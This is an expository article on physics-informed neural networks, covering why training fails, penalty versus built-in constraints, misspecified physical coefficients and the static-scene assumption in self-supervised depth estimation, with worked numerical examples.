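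The deciding experiment uses the wave equation, uₜₜ = 4uₓₓ, which describes a vibrating string. All the networks in this table used double precision.

| Collocation points | Gradient penalty | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,201 | no | 0.8% error | Xu and colleagues |
| 144 | no | failed | Andersen and Matsubara |
| 144 | yes | 0.04% error | Andersen and Matsubara |

The first two rows differ in network and software as well as in the number of points. The last two are a fairer comparison because they share the same precision and the same 12 × 12 grid. Only the network with the penalty succeeded, so low precision can't explain why the other one failed. The 144 points were also enough to capture the solution, even though its fastest part oscillates three times between t = 0 and t = 1 and the grid has only 12 rows in time.

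The convection experiment is less conclusive. Andersen and Matsubara used 400 collocation points in single precision with β = 50. An ordinary PINN failed, but adding the gradient penalty made it succeed. A penalty on the squared size of the weights also worked, though more slowly. They take this as evidence that double precision isn't necessary. But Xu and colleagues had found that growing weights make rounding errors worse, so a penalty that keeps the weights small would help under either explanation. Andersen and Matsubara also describe the failed run's training loss, about 0.1, as close to the global minimum. But outputting zero everywhere gives a loss of 0.5 and the fading wave gives 0.013, so a loss of 0.1 suggests that the network had not finished fitting even its own training points. The high loss on new points is better evidence of overfitting.

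### Which failures does each explanation cover?

Andersen and Matsubara make an exception to their overfitting explanation for the Allen–Cahn equation, which models a mixture separating into two phases with sharp boundaries. They trained on 4,096 points because a coarser grid would miss those boundaries. In single precision, the training loss and the loss on new points stopped falling at the same time. The network was doing equally badly everywhere, which suggests a problem with optimisation rather than overfitting. Switching to double precision solved this problem without any penalty term. Much later in the same run, the loss on new points began to rise again, so the network was starting to overfit. Double precision combined with the gradient penalty gave the best result, an error of 0.04%.

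| Case | Evidence | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wave, 144 points, double precision | Low loss only at the training points, and the gradient penalty repairs it | Overfitting |
| Convection, 400 points, single precision | Loss much higher on new points, and penalties repair it | Mainly overfitting |
| Convection, 10,201 points, single precision | Continuing in double precision repairs it | Training stopped too soon |
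| Allen–Cahn, 4,096 points, single precision | Both losses stall together, and double precision repairs it | Training stopped too soon |
| Allen–Cahn, late in double-precision training | Loss on new points rises again | Overfitting |

The convection equation appears twice because training on it can fail for different reasons. Krishnapriyan and colleagues used 10,000 collocation points in their experiments with time segments, and ordinary training still left an error of 74% at β = 30. Overfitting is a poor explanation, since on an even grid the rows of points would be only about a hundredth of a time unit apart, and the network's output would have to drop very steeply for the drop to fit between them. Low precision is a better explanation, although they don't state which precision they used.

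The original explanation is partly right, because these equations are hard to optimise, as the stalled Allen–Cahn run shows. But the experiment that resumed training in double precision is evidence against a barrier around the failed solution, at least for convection. Xu and colleagues also trained on the convection equation in single precision from 2,000 different sets of random weights, and every run failed. They argue that if the true solution had a separate basin, some of those starting points should have led to it.

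### A complete specification and a finite sample of it

The table of possible convection functions contains two losses. One is an average over the whole domain, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. The other is an average over chosen points, and training uses only this one. The convection equation and its conditions determine the solution completely, but the training loss does not.

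*On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) formalises this distinction, calling the average over the domain the theoretical risk and the average over sampled points the empirical risk. It shows that ordinary PINN training can drive the empirical risk towards its minimum while the theoretical risk stays large, using examples in which the networks' derivatives grow without limit. The sudden drop is a simple case. If the amplitude falls from 1 to 0 within a time w, the mean squared residual over the whole domain is at least 1/(2w). Halving the gap between rows therefore makes a hidden drop twice as steep and doubles the violation missing from the training loss.

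Their first remedy is a penalty on the size of the weights that shrinks slowly as the number of points grows. They prove that the theoretical risk then approaches its minimum, but this does not guarantee that the network approaches the solution. They therefore add a second penalty, on the size of the function's derivatives, and prove that the network then does approach the solution for linear equations. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) explains the difficulty by a lack of *coercivity*, which roughly means that a function with a small risk must be close to a solution. The equations people solve with PINNs typically don't have this property, according to the paper. Even for the simple equation of the fading wave, a loss of 0.013 over the whole domain allowed an error of 76%.

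A dense grid doesn't remove the difference between the two losses. Andersen and Matsubara suggest that double precision succeeds on 10,201 points partly because so many points over-determine the problem. But the network that Xu and colleagues describe has about 527,000 weights, which outnumber the points by 50 to 1 even with the initial and boundary points included. The sparse wave experiment had about 50,000 weights and 444 points. The denser grid does narrow the gaps between points. A wrong function must change about nine times as fast to fit between rows 0.01 apart as between rows 0.09 apart, and training seems less likely to produce such a function. As with the differential equation that Lagaris and colleagues solved from ten points, the result depends on which functions the network tends to learn.

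Collocation points need no labels, so adding more is an obvious first response. But every training step evaluates the derivatives at every point, so more points take more computing time. Raissi and colleagues warn that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 101 points per dimension, a problem with one dimension of space and one of time needs 10,201 points. With three dimensions of space, it needs about 104 million. The gradient penalty imposes three conditions at each point instead of one. Andersen and Matsubara say that computing the extra derivatives roughly doubles the computation per step in theory, but they made up for this through faster convergence and smaller grids. On the convection equation, they used 800 points in total, compared with 10,403 in the earlier work, and reached a much lower error.

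### Measuring the loss at new points

Without knowing the solution, a designer can test for overfitting by computing the same loss at new points after training. If the training loss is low and the new loss is high, the network has overfitted its collocation points, and more points or a gradient penalty may help. If both are high, training has stalled, and higher precision or a curriculum is more promising. This check takes little computation because it doesn't have to be repeated at every training step.

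A check at new points can miss a small region of failure if it uses too few of them. In the earlier table, the sudden drop occupies 5% of the domain. A sample of 10,000 random points would put about 500 in that strip, where the residual is enormous, but a sample of 20 would miss the strip about a third of the time. A low average loss can also hide local violations of the equation. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026) lists this among the standard weaknesses of PINNs, along with spreading points evenly, which can leave too few where the solution is complicated. A map of the residual shows where the violations are, as it did for the weight on a spring.

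The designer also has to measure every term. The fading wave's residual for the convection equation is exactly zero at every point in the domain, so the error shows up only in the boundary term.

Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, found the same weakness in problems with two linked equations. In one problem, a quantity q must equal the slope of u and also satisfy a second equation. Musah trained pairs of networks, one with the link between q and u built in and the other with only a weak penalty for breaking it, and compared their residuals for the second equation at new points. In 53 of 64 pairs, the network with the penalty had the lower residual but had broken the link. It could satisfy the second equation more easily because its q didn't have to match its u. Choosing between these networks by that residual alone would usually have meant choosing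 the wrong one, though the exact rate may not be reliable because some figures in the preprint's text disagree with its tables.

Low values for every term in the loss at new points are good evidence that the network has solved the equation the designer wrote down. This check can't detect a wrong value of β, because it uses the same β as the training loss. A given loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed error. In the single-precision experiments by Xu and colleagues, the error was 76% on the convection equation at a loss of 0.013, but 28% on the wave equation at a slightly higher loss of 0.017. To find out how low the loss has to be, a designer can first train on a version of the problem with a known solution and compare the loss with the actual error.

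## Should a constraint be a penalty or be built into the model?

A PINN's loss is a sum of several terms, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each one. The simplest illustration has a single unknown number u. One term of the loss pulls u towards 1, and a penalty with weight k pulls it towards 0:

(u − 1)² + ku².

Setting the derivative, 2(u − 1) + 2ku, to zero gives u = 1/(1 + k). The minimum is at 0.5 when k = 1, at 0.1 when k = 9 and at 0.01 when k = 99. No finite k brings u to exactly 0, and better training can't help, because even perfect training stops at 1/(1 + k).

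The weight affects the answer only because the two terms conflict. If the equation and boundary values in a PINN are correct, the true solution makes every term zero, so it is the best solution whatever the weights are. Terms conflict when labels are noisy, when a law holds only approximately, or when the network is too small to satisfy every term at once.

Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, trained a network on labels y = x², for x between 1 and 2, with a penalty for any output above x. The labels exceed x by 0.83 on average. With a penalty weight of 100, which the paper uses in similar examples, the formula predicts that the outputs will exceed x by an average of 0.83/101, or about 0.008. The measured average was also 0.008.

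They also trained networks to predict the flows and compositions in a distillation column, using six equations, such as "what flows in must flow out", and labels from a simulator.

| Treatment of the six equations | Mean squared error on new labels | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.00000004 | 0.239 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.205 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 0.034 | 0.109 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 0.087 | 0.025 |
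| Penalty, weight 100 | 0.108 | 0.003 |
| Built in | 0.111 | 0.0000002 |

The network in the first row fits the labels almost perfectly and still violates the equations, so the labels must violate them too. Each weight therefore gives a different compromise between fitting the labels and satisfying the equations, which makes the weight part of the specification. Domain knowledge is seldom enough to set the weight. An engineer may know that mass is conserved without knowing how much imbalance to accept for a given gain in accuracy. The right weight also depends on the units, since switching from kilograms to grams multiplies a squared violation by a million. Stewart and Ermon chose their weights for the walking man by reasoning about the loss rather than from knowledge of walking.

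### When one term dominates training

Even when one solution satisfies every term, the weights affect whether training finds it. *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* (Wang, Teng and Perdikaris, 2020) trained PINNs on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a fixed frequency, with equal weights on the equation and the boundary values. The boundary term's gradients were far smaller than the equation term's, so the trained networks nearly satisfied the equation but missed the boundary values.

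The imbalance comes from the second derivatives, as in Basir and Senocak's experiments. For a solution of the form sin(Cx), the equation's gradients can grow as C⁴, so doubling the number of oscillations can make them 16 times larger.

Their remedy adjusts the boundary weight during training. Every ten steps, the algorithm divides the largest gradient of the equation term by the average size of the boundary term's gradients, then moves the boundary weight most of the way towards the result. Across nine network sizes, this reduced the error from 8–31% to 0.5–5.4%. On another wave equation, the error fell from 17.9% to 1.1% without increasing training time.

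Gradients can also point in opposing directions, a problem Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint*. Suppose a network has two weights, and the best direction for lowering the equation loss is (4, 0), while the best direction for lowering the boundary loss is (−1, 1). A small step along their sum, (3, 1), raises the boundary loss, because (3 × −1) + (1 × 1) is negative. A *conflict-free update* removes from each direction the part that opposes the other. This leaves (2, 2) and (0, 1), and a small step along their sum, (2, 3), lowers both losses.

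Neither remedy can resolve a real conflict between terms. In the one-number problem, moving u in either direction between 0 and 1 lowers one term and raises the other, so a conflict-free method stops wherever it starts. Wang and colleagues' rule, applied in full, sets k to (1 − u)/u, which makes the two gradients cancel, so u stops moving there too. The answer therefore depends on the starting point in both cases.

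### Satisfying boundary conditions by construction

Suppose u must be zero at x = 0 and x = 1. The designer can train a network N but define the solution as

u(x) = x(1 − x)N(x).

The factor x is zero at one end and 1 − x is zero at the other, so no setting of the network's weights can violate the condition. If the equation is u″ = −2, the correct solution is x(1 − x), and the network has to learn that N = 1. The residual, by the product rule, is

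x(1 − x)N″ + 2(1 − 2x)N′ − 2N + 2.

Training minimises its average square at the collocation points. The loss has no boundary term, so there is no weight to choose.

For other boundary values, the designer adds a function that already has them. If u must be 2 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1, the formula becomes 2 + 3x + x(1 − x)N(x). *Reliability-Aware Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (2026) gives the general version, in which a "mask" that is zero on the boundary multiplies the network. Some masks rule out the correct solution. If the correct solution is x(1 − x), its slope at x = 0 is 1. The mask x²(1 − x) is also zero at both ends, but it forces the slope of u to be zero at x = 0. Only N(x) = 1/x would give the right answer, and that is infinite at x = 0.

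The same paper enforces a periodic condition by changing the network's inputs. If the network receives sin x and cos x instead of x, its output must be the same at x = 0 and x = 2π. In the convection problem, this would exclude the fading wave, which re-enters weaker after each crossing. It wouldn't exclude the sudden drop to zero, because a constant zero also satisfies the periodic condition.

Designers can also build in some laws that hold throughout the domain. In two dimensions, the velocity (v, w) of an incompressible fluid must satisfy ∂v/∂x + ∂w/∂y = 0. If the network outputs a single function ψ, and software computes v = ∂ψ/∂y and w = −∂ψ/∂x, the two terms always cancel. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on fluid in a box with a moving lid. When they used a penalty for incompressibility, none of their four types of PINN produced a reasonable flow, even with adaptive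 weights. With ψ, three of the four agreed well with a conventional simulation, and the best had an error of 3%. The ordinary PINN still failed, so building in one constraint didn't remove the need to balance the others. Using ψ also made training take more computation, because the equations then involve third derivatives.

### Moving each output to the nearest allowed point

Another option is to let the network make an unrestricted prediction and then correct it. *Projection* replaces the prediction with the closest point that satisfies the constraint. In an example from Iftakher and colleagues, two outputs must satisfy y₁ + ½y₂ = c, where c depends on the input. The correction takes two steps:

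1. Compute the violation, r = y₁ + ½y₂ − c.
2. Subtract 0.8r from y₁ and 0.4r from y₂.

If c = 5 and the network predicts (3, 6), then r = 1 and the corrected prediction is (2.2, 5.6), which satisfies the constraint. The correct answer is (2, 6), so the projection reduces the error from 1 to 0.45. For a linear constraint like this one, projection never moves a prediction further from a correct answer that satisfies the constraint. During training, the loss compares the corrected prediction with the label, so the network learns to make predictions that are accurate after correction.

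There is usually no formula for satisfying a nonlinear constraint, so the model has to solve a system of equations for every prediction. In the distillation example, this takes up to 30 rounds of approximation. If the rounds converge, the result satisfies the constraint, but it may not be the closest such point to the network's original output.

Four of the six distillation equations are linear in the outputs, and the simulator's labels satisfy them almost exactly. With only these four as constraints, projection gave a mean squared error of 0.00015 on new labels, compared with 0.00065 for a penalty and 0.00019 for no constraint. Projection also did best in two smaller tests with correct constraints. But in one of them, every network was still far from fitting formulas as simple as 8x³ + 5 when training stopped, so that result is better evidence that projection speeds up training than that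 it makes the final model more accurate.

*Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) applies projection to quantities whose total an equation conserves. In the convection problem, for example, the integral of u² over space is always π. Rescaling the output at each moment to restore this value would exclude both the fading wave and the sudden drop. A sudden sideways shift of the wave between two rows of collocation points could still go undetected, because it doesn't change the integral.

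### Adjusting the penalty during training

When neither method is practical, the designer can train repeatedly with increasingly large penalties. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) lists this as one of three standard approaches, along with exact formulas and augmented Lagrangian methods. In the one-number problem, raising k from 9 to 999 moves u from 0.1 to 0.001, but it also makes the loss curve a hundred times more sharply. Gradient descent then overshoots unless its step size is below 1/(1 + k), or 0.001. In a network, such small steps slow progress on all the other terms.

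An *augmented Lagrangian* method avoids the need for an enormous weight. It adds a term μu to the loss, where μ is a number called a multiplier:

(u − 1)² + μu + ku².

The method starts with μ = 0. In each round, it minimises the loss over u and then adds 2ku to μ. The minimum is at u = (1 − μ/2)/(1 + k). With k = 1, the first four rounds are as follows.

| Round | μ | u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
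| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.0625 |

The violation halves each time, while an ordinary penalty with the same weight would leave u at 0.5. The multiplier approaches 2, the value that cancels the gradient of (u − 1)² at u = 0.

*Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each boundary point. This balances the loss terms without much tuning, but it requires storing three more numbers per point, so the paper recommends it only for selected constraints. *Fundamentals of Regression* (2025), a tutorial, notes that solving for multipliers as well as the function is numerically harder. Both papers call the result a hard constraint, but outputs can still violate it because training enforces it only at the chosen points, and only as far as training has converged.

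### The limits of building constraints in

*Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025), a review, recommends considering hard constraints first. It prefers penalties when a constraint needn't hold strictly, or when building it in would be very difficult or would slow training a lot. For an ordinary PINN, the differential equation itself is usually very difficult to build in, because that would take a formula that covers all its solutions. The convection equation has one, since every smooth function of x − βt is a solution, but most equations that people need a computer to solve have no such formula.

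Complicated boundaries are another obstacle because exact formulas for them are not always feasible, as Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Analysis of Automatic Differentiation versus Discretization-based Constraints*. Some methods build in conditions on the slope at a boundary by having the network learn extra functions, but those functions need their own penalties to stay consistent with the solution throughout the domain. Inequalities on derivatives are hard to build in for a similar reason. A network can easily keep u between two limits by squashing its output into that range, but this doesn't limit how steeply u changes.

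A false constraint does more damage when it is built in. In the experiment with y = x² and outputs limited to x, projection gave a mean squared error of 0.99 on new labels, compared with 0.03 for no constraint. The best permitted answer is y = x, so more data or training couldn't have helped. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 would have moved the outputs only about 1% of the way from the label to the limit. With the weight of 100, the penalised network was almost as wrong as the projected one.

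The full distillation problem may be a case of this. The labels satisfy four of the six equations, so the conflict must come from the other two, which balance the amounts of two refrigerants. A simulator should conserve both, so the equations as written may not match the data. One possible cause is mixed units, since the paper gives flows in kilograms per hour and compositions as mole fractions.

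### Choosing between trained models

In most of Musah's pairs of networks, the penalised network had the lower equation residual but violated a required relationship between two quantities. The one-number problem shows why, if (u − 1)² stands for the equation residual and u = 0 for the constraint. Building in the constraint gives a residual of 1. A penalty with k = 1 lowers the residual to 0.25 by letting u move to 0.5, which violates the constraint.

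Musah makes the same argument for differential equations. The networks that are free to break an identity include all those that obey it, so their lowest possible residual is never higher than that of the networks built to obey it. If both versions could represent the exact solution and training found it, both residuals would be zero. The penalised version has an advantage only when the networks don't reach the exact solution, as was the case in Musah's experiments.

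The penalised network had both the lower residual and a broken link in 23 of 32 pairs on one problem and 30 of 32 on another, or 53 of 64 in total. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the numbers come from a single-author preprint that is inconsistent in places. Its counts for the separate network designs add up to 43, not 53. On a third problem, the text reports a gap of 9.37% between two residuals that differ by 1.3% in the table.

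The penalty weight in the 64 pairs was only 0.001, which makes violations likely. Musah tried a weight of 1 in a single comparison, on the third problem, and the residual was 0.112. A network that output zero everywhere would have a residual of about 0.18, so this one had learned little, and the comparison doesn't show whether a larger weight solves the problem. The count of 53 doesn't measure how much less accurate the penalised solutions were.

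The distillation results are stronger evidence about the effect of the weight, though they concern fit to labels and not an equation residual. Over a thousandfold range of weights, the network that fit the labels better always violated the constraint more. In the fluid experiment, building in incompressibility turned three useless predictions into good ones, so the choice between a penalty and a built-in constraint can also affect accuracy. But Wang and colleagues don't report the residuals needed to tell whether choosing the model with the lowest residual would have picked the right one.

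Musah recommends discarding any network that violates an identity or boundary condition by more than a set tolerance at new points, then comparing the residuals of the rest. Some wrong solutions still pass. A network trained with the driving force removed from the equation passed every check, although its flow had only a few per cent of the correct enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid rotates.

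## What happens when the encoded knowledge is false?

Domain knowledge can be false because the designer enters the wrong value for a constant, relies on an assumption that holds for most of the data but not all of it, or leaves out an effect that matters. Musah, for example, trained a network without the driving force, and it solved the wrong equation.

A cooling rod illustrates all three. Suppose a thin rod runs from x = 0 to x = π, its ends stay at temperature zero, and its temperature at the start is sin x. If no heat escapes through its sides, the temperature u obeys

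uₜ = Duₓₓ,

where D measures how quickly heat spreads through the material and uₓₓ is the curvature of the temperature profile. The solution is e^(−Dt) sin x. Suppose that D is really 1. The table gives the temperature at the middle of the rod at t = 1.

| Mistake | Equation in the loss | Equation the rod obeys | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | uₜ = 2uₓₓ | uₜ = uₓₓ | 0.14 | 0.37 |
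| Omitted effect (heat escapes) | uₜ = uₓₓ | uₜ = uₓₓ − ½u | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Assumption with exceptions (a few rods leak) | uₜ = uₓₓ | uₜ = uₓₓ − ½u for leaky rods only | 0.37 | 0.37 for most rods, 0.22 for leaky ones |

All the wrong predictions have a loss of exactly zero. The residual is zero at new points too, so measuring the loss there doesn't reveal the error, although it can expose a network that has failed under correct physics. The correct temperatures, e^(−t) sin x, have a positive loss because their residual with D = 2 is uₜ − 2uₓₓ = u. Better training therefore moves the network away from them.

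The loss could reveal the mistake only if it also included something that conflicts with the false premise, such as a thermometer reading. The initial and boundary conditions don't conflict with it, since a rod of any material can have an initial temperature of sin x and cold ends.

### Wrong coefficients

The missing factor of one half in the pillow experiment only changed the scale of the output, but a wrong coefficient in a differential equation usually changes how the solution develops. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained PINNs on three problems, first with the correct coefficient and then with values that were too high, and measured the relative difference between the two sets of predictions.

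The clearest results are for convection–diffusion in two dimensions, which describes, for example, a patch of dye drifting with a current as it spreads. In these tests, D, the rate of spreading, was raised by 5% to 200%. The column for exact solutions comes from a follow-up, McShannon and Dietrich's *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026).

| Increase in D | Training loss | Difference between networks | Difference between exact solutions |
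|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000006 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.000008 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.000008 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 0.000010 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0.000011 | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| 100% | 0.000021 | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| 200% | 0.000025 | 40.5% | 35.5% |

The networks differ by about as much as the exact solutions do, so each network solved the equation in its loss. After one unit of time, the centre of the correct patch falls to a third of its starting height, while the centre of a patch with three times the spreading falls to a seventh.

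The loss rises about fourfold, but a designer who has trained only the wrong network has nothing to compare it with, and a loss of 0.000025 looks like success. The rise may also be partly chance, because most rows come from a single training run each.

On Burgers' equation, the loss was lower when the encoded viscosity was wrong. The average loss was 0.011 with the correct viscosity and 0.0001 with three times that value, although the solution with the higher viscosity was 8% off. Higher viscosity smooths out the steep front, which makes the solution easier for a network to fit. A designer who tried both values and kept the one with the lower loss would have chosen the wrong viscosity.

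### A less convincing result

McShannon and Dietrich report the largest errors in their main comparison for fluid in a box with a moving lid. The coefficient here is the Reynolds number, which is higher when viscosity matters less. Raising it from 400 to 800 changed the predictions by 71%, while the loss fell from 0.0088 to 0.0071.

These percentages compare one trained network with another, so they don't measure how far the predicted flow was from the true flow. Networks trained in the same way can also differ widely. In one test, three networks trained with the same wrong Reynolds number had a spread of 0.470 among themselves, but differed from the network trained with the correct one by only 0.175. A larger mistake in the Reynolds number also doesn't always change the predictions more. In single runs where the correct value was 100, using 90 changed the predictions by 62.5%, but using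 50 changed them by only 13.4%.

Pressure may explain some of this scatter. The equations determine pressure only up to an added constant, which McShannon and Dietrich did not fix, so the constant can vary from run to run. For this reason, they excluded pressure when they compared the three networks. If the other percentages include pressure, part of the difference is meaningless.

The follow-up compares some of the networks with an established numerical benchmark for a Reynolds number of 400. Even networks trained with the correct value had errors of 10% to 63%, and networks trained at 600 were at most 1.8 times worse. In another set of runs, however, McShannon and Dietrich found that networks trained with the correct value differed from one another by 18% on average and from those trained with a wrong value by 133%. A wrong Reynolds number can therefore change what the network learns, but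 the 71% is not a reliable estimate of the damage.

### Recovering the coefficient from the network

A network that closely satisfies its equation carries information about the coefficient in that equation. McShannon and Dietrich recover the coefficient with a parameter sweep. They freeze the network's weights, compute the residual for 31 values of the coefficient, and find the value that gives the smallest residual. The sweep requires no retraining or measured data.

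For three networks trained at a Reynolds number of 100, the residual was smallest at Reynolds numbers between 100 and 105. For three trained at 150, it was smallest between 145 and 155. The sweep also recovered the doubled viscosity in Burgers' equation and the tripled D in convection–diffusion.

The follow-up replaces the sweep with a formula. If the residual has the form A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, the value that minimises its average square is

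ν̂ = Σ AᵢBᵢ / Σ Bᵢ²,

with the sums running over the chosen points. For the rod, A is uₜ and B is uₓₓ. A network trained with D = 2 outputs e^(−2t) sin x, for which uₜ = −2u and uₓₓ = −u. The formula gives 2Σu²/Σu² = 2. If the documentation for the model gives D as 1, the mismatch exposes the mistake.

The estimate is exact only if the network satisfies its equation exactly. To judge whether a mismatch is too large to be due to chance, McShannon and Dietrich recompute the estimate many times on randomly chosen regions and measure how much it varies. On Burgers' equation, this test wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks. It caught all 30 networks whose viscosity was wrong by 2% or more, and 9 of 12 whose viscosity was wrong by 1%.

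Those figures apply only to that problem. In the box of fluid, the lid's speed jumps at the corners, which no smooth network can reproduce, and the estimated coefficient was off by 11.9%. Smoothing the jump reduced this error to 0.085%. The designer also has to know which coefficient might be wrong, and the formula works only if the residual depends linearly on that coefficient.

The sweep finds the coefficient used in training, which may differ from the true one. If an engineer wrongly believes that D is 2, the documentation and the loss will both contain 2, and the sweep will return 2. The sweep can't catch this mistake, though it can catch a typing error or a mix-up of units between the documentation and the code.

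McShannon and Dietrich studied a case where a false belief should, in principle, be detectable from the residual. Their example was a model equation for fluids whose solutions can become infinitely steep in a finite time. Smooth solutions of the form they wanted exist only for particular values of a rate, one of which is about 1.1808. At nearby values, no smooth function should satisfy the equation. Yet when they used a rate up to 2% too high in both the equation and the network's design, the residual was as small as for networks given the correct rate. More precise training might reveal the difference, but they did not test this.

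Even perfect training would not reveal an error in an ordinary equation like the rod's. A single thermometer reading at the middle of the rod would, because the temperature there is 0.37, not 0.14.

### Depth from video and the static-scene assumption

An assumption with exceptions is harder to correct, because there is no single wrong value to fix. A well-studied example is depth estimation, where a network takes one photograph and predicts the distance to whatever appears at each pixel. The labels usually come from laser scanners or other depth sensors, which are expensive to use at scale. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained a network on unlabelled video from a moving car instead.

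The training works as follows.

1. One network predicts the depth of every pixel in a frame.
2. Another network estimates how the camera moved between this frame and a neighbouring one.
3. From the depths and the camera's motion, a program calculates where each point should appear in the neighbouring frame.
4. The program copies the colours from those places to rebuild the original frame.

The basic loss measures how far the rebuilt frames differ from the original:

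L = Σ pe(Iₜ, Iₜ′→ₜ),

where Iₜ is the original frame, Iₜ′→ₜ is the version rebuilt from a neighbouring frame Iₜ′, and pe combines differences in colour with differences in local pattern. Godard and colleagues use the smaller of the two errors at each pixel instead of their sum, so that a point hidden in one neighbouring frame can still match the other. They also add a small penalty for uneven depth.

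To see how this loss constrains depth, suppose the camera moves straight ahead by a distance d. A point at depth Z that appears r pixels from the centre of the image moves outwards to

rZ / (Z − d).

If d is 1 metre and r is 90 pixels, a point 10 metres away moves to 100 pixels from the centre, and a point 100 metres away moves only to 90.9. Predicting the wrong depth therefore puts the point in the wrong place. The formula can't determine the overall scale, because doubling d and every depth leaves the picture unchanged. Before scoring each image, Godard and colleagues rescale the predicted depths so that their median matches that of the measured depths.

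The calculation assumes that only the camera moves. A car driving ahead at the camera's speed stays at 90 pixels, and a stationary point could do that only if it were infinitely far away. The next table gives the depth that best explains the movement of a car that is really 10 metres ahead.

| What the car is doing | Depth with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standing still | 10 metres |
| Driving ahead at half the camera's speed | 20 metres |
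| Driving ahead at the camera's speed | infinite |
| Approaching at the camera's speed | 5 metres |

For all three moving cars, the true depth of 10 metres has a higher loss than the wrong one. The network sees only one image when it predicts depth, so it can learn to associate the appearance of a car with a great distance. Godard and colleagues describe "holes" of infinite depth where the image shows objects that were usually moving in the training videos. (Their own network can't output more than 100 units, so in practice a hole is a depth near that limit.)

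Their repair removes suspicious pixels from the loss. Each pixel has a weight μ, which is 1 if

min pe(Iₜ, Iₜ′→ₜ) < min pe(Iₜ, Iₜ′)

and 0 otherwise, where the minimum runs over the neighbouring frames. A pixel therefore counts only if the rebuilt frame matches the original better than the neighbouring frame does without any changes. A car that keeps pace with the camera looks the same in both frames, so rebuilding brings no improvement and its pixels drop out. The network then has to learn the depth of cars from other examples, such as parked ones. The mask also removes whole frames when the camera stands still, for example at traffic lights.

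Godard and colleagues tested the mask on KITTI, a standard set of driving scenes, by removing it from their full method.

| Version | Average relative error | Squared relative error |
|---|---|---|
| With the mask | 11.5% | 0.903 |
| Without a mask | 12.0% | 1.097 |
| With a mask that a network learns to predict | 12.3% | 1.177 |

The mask reduced the squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, by 18%. The average error improved only slightly, probably because most pixels in a street scene belong to things that don't move. An average over all pixels barely reflects errors on the few that show moving cars, which matter most to a driver.

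The mask doesn't remove every exception. A car driving at half the camera's speed changes position in the image, and the rebuilt frame matches it well if the network places it at 20 metres. The unaltered frame matches it less well, so the mask keeps the misleading pixels.

### How depth networks are trained now

Most leading general-purpose depth models no longer learn mainly by rebuilding video frames. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), places that approach before the current generation of large models, which train on labelled photographs, computer-generated images and images labelled by other networks. Depth Anything, for example, used 1.5 million labelled images and another 62 million labelled by a model.

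*Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trains a "teacher" network on computer-generated scenes, where every depth is known exactly. The teacher then predicts depth for real photographs. These predictions give only relative depth, so the paper aligns them with whatever sensor measurements exist, even if these are sparse or noisy. The aligned predictions become the labels for the final model.

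Labels from sensors can be wrong too. Depth sensors often fail on glass and mirrors, and *OptiGeo* (2026) uses a similar teacher to replace the faulty parts of real labels. This relies on a different assumption, that what the teacher learned from artificial scenes also holds in real ones.

Researchers still train networks on video, often with help from large pretrained models. *JEPADepth* (2026) combines the loss for rebuilding frames with another that requires the network to predict features of hidden image patches. *GeoSurDepth* (2026) uses Depth Anything's output to guide the network where the rebuilding loss is unreliable, but also shows an example where Depth Anything misjudged the depth of a truck in front. *Unified 3D Scene Understanding Through Physical World Modeling* (2026) reports that the video-trained methods it used for comparison still struggle with moving scenes because they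 assume static geometry.

### Learning a missing effect

Discarding exceptions doesn't help when an equation omits something that affects all the data. If the designer has some measurements, they can train a network to estimate the missing part. *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) uses one network to predict the solution and another to produce a correction from that prediction and the problem's inputs. The correction is added to the equation's residual, and training fits it together with the available data.

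For the leaky rod, the corrected equation is

uₜ = Duₓₓ + c,

where c is the learned correction. The true temperature is e^(−1.5t) sin x, so uₜ = −1.5u and uₓₓ = −u. If the designer knows that D is 1, then c must be −0.5u, which is exactly the missing heat loss. But if training also has to find D, every value of D fits the measurements, as long as c = (D − 1.5)u.

The right-hand column of this table shows what happens if the designer applies the same correction to another rod, whose temperature starts at sin 2x.

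| Learned D | Learned correction | Cooling rate of the original rod | Cooling rate of the new rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −0.5u | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0 | −1.5u | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | +1.5u | 1.5 | 10.5 |

With D = 0, heat no longer spreads along the rod, and the correction replaces the physics it was meant to supplement. With D = 3, the correction acts as a source of heat that cancels the excessive spreading. A penalty on large corrections would favour D = 1.5 and c = 0, which wrongly includes the heat loss in D.

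Measuring both rods would determine D if the designer knew that the correction was a fixed multiple of the temperature, −ku. The two cooling rates would give D + k = 1.5 and 4D + k = 4.5, so D = 1 and k = 0.5. But if the correction could take any value at any place and time, and could differ between rods, every D would still fit both sets of measurements.

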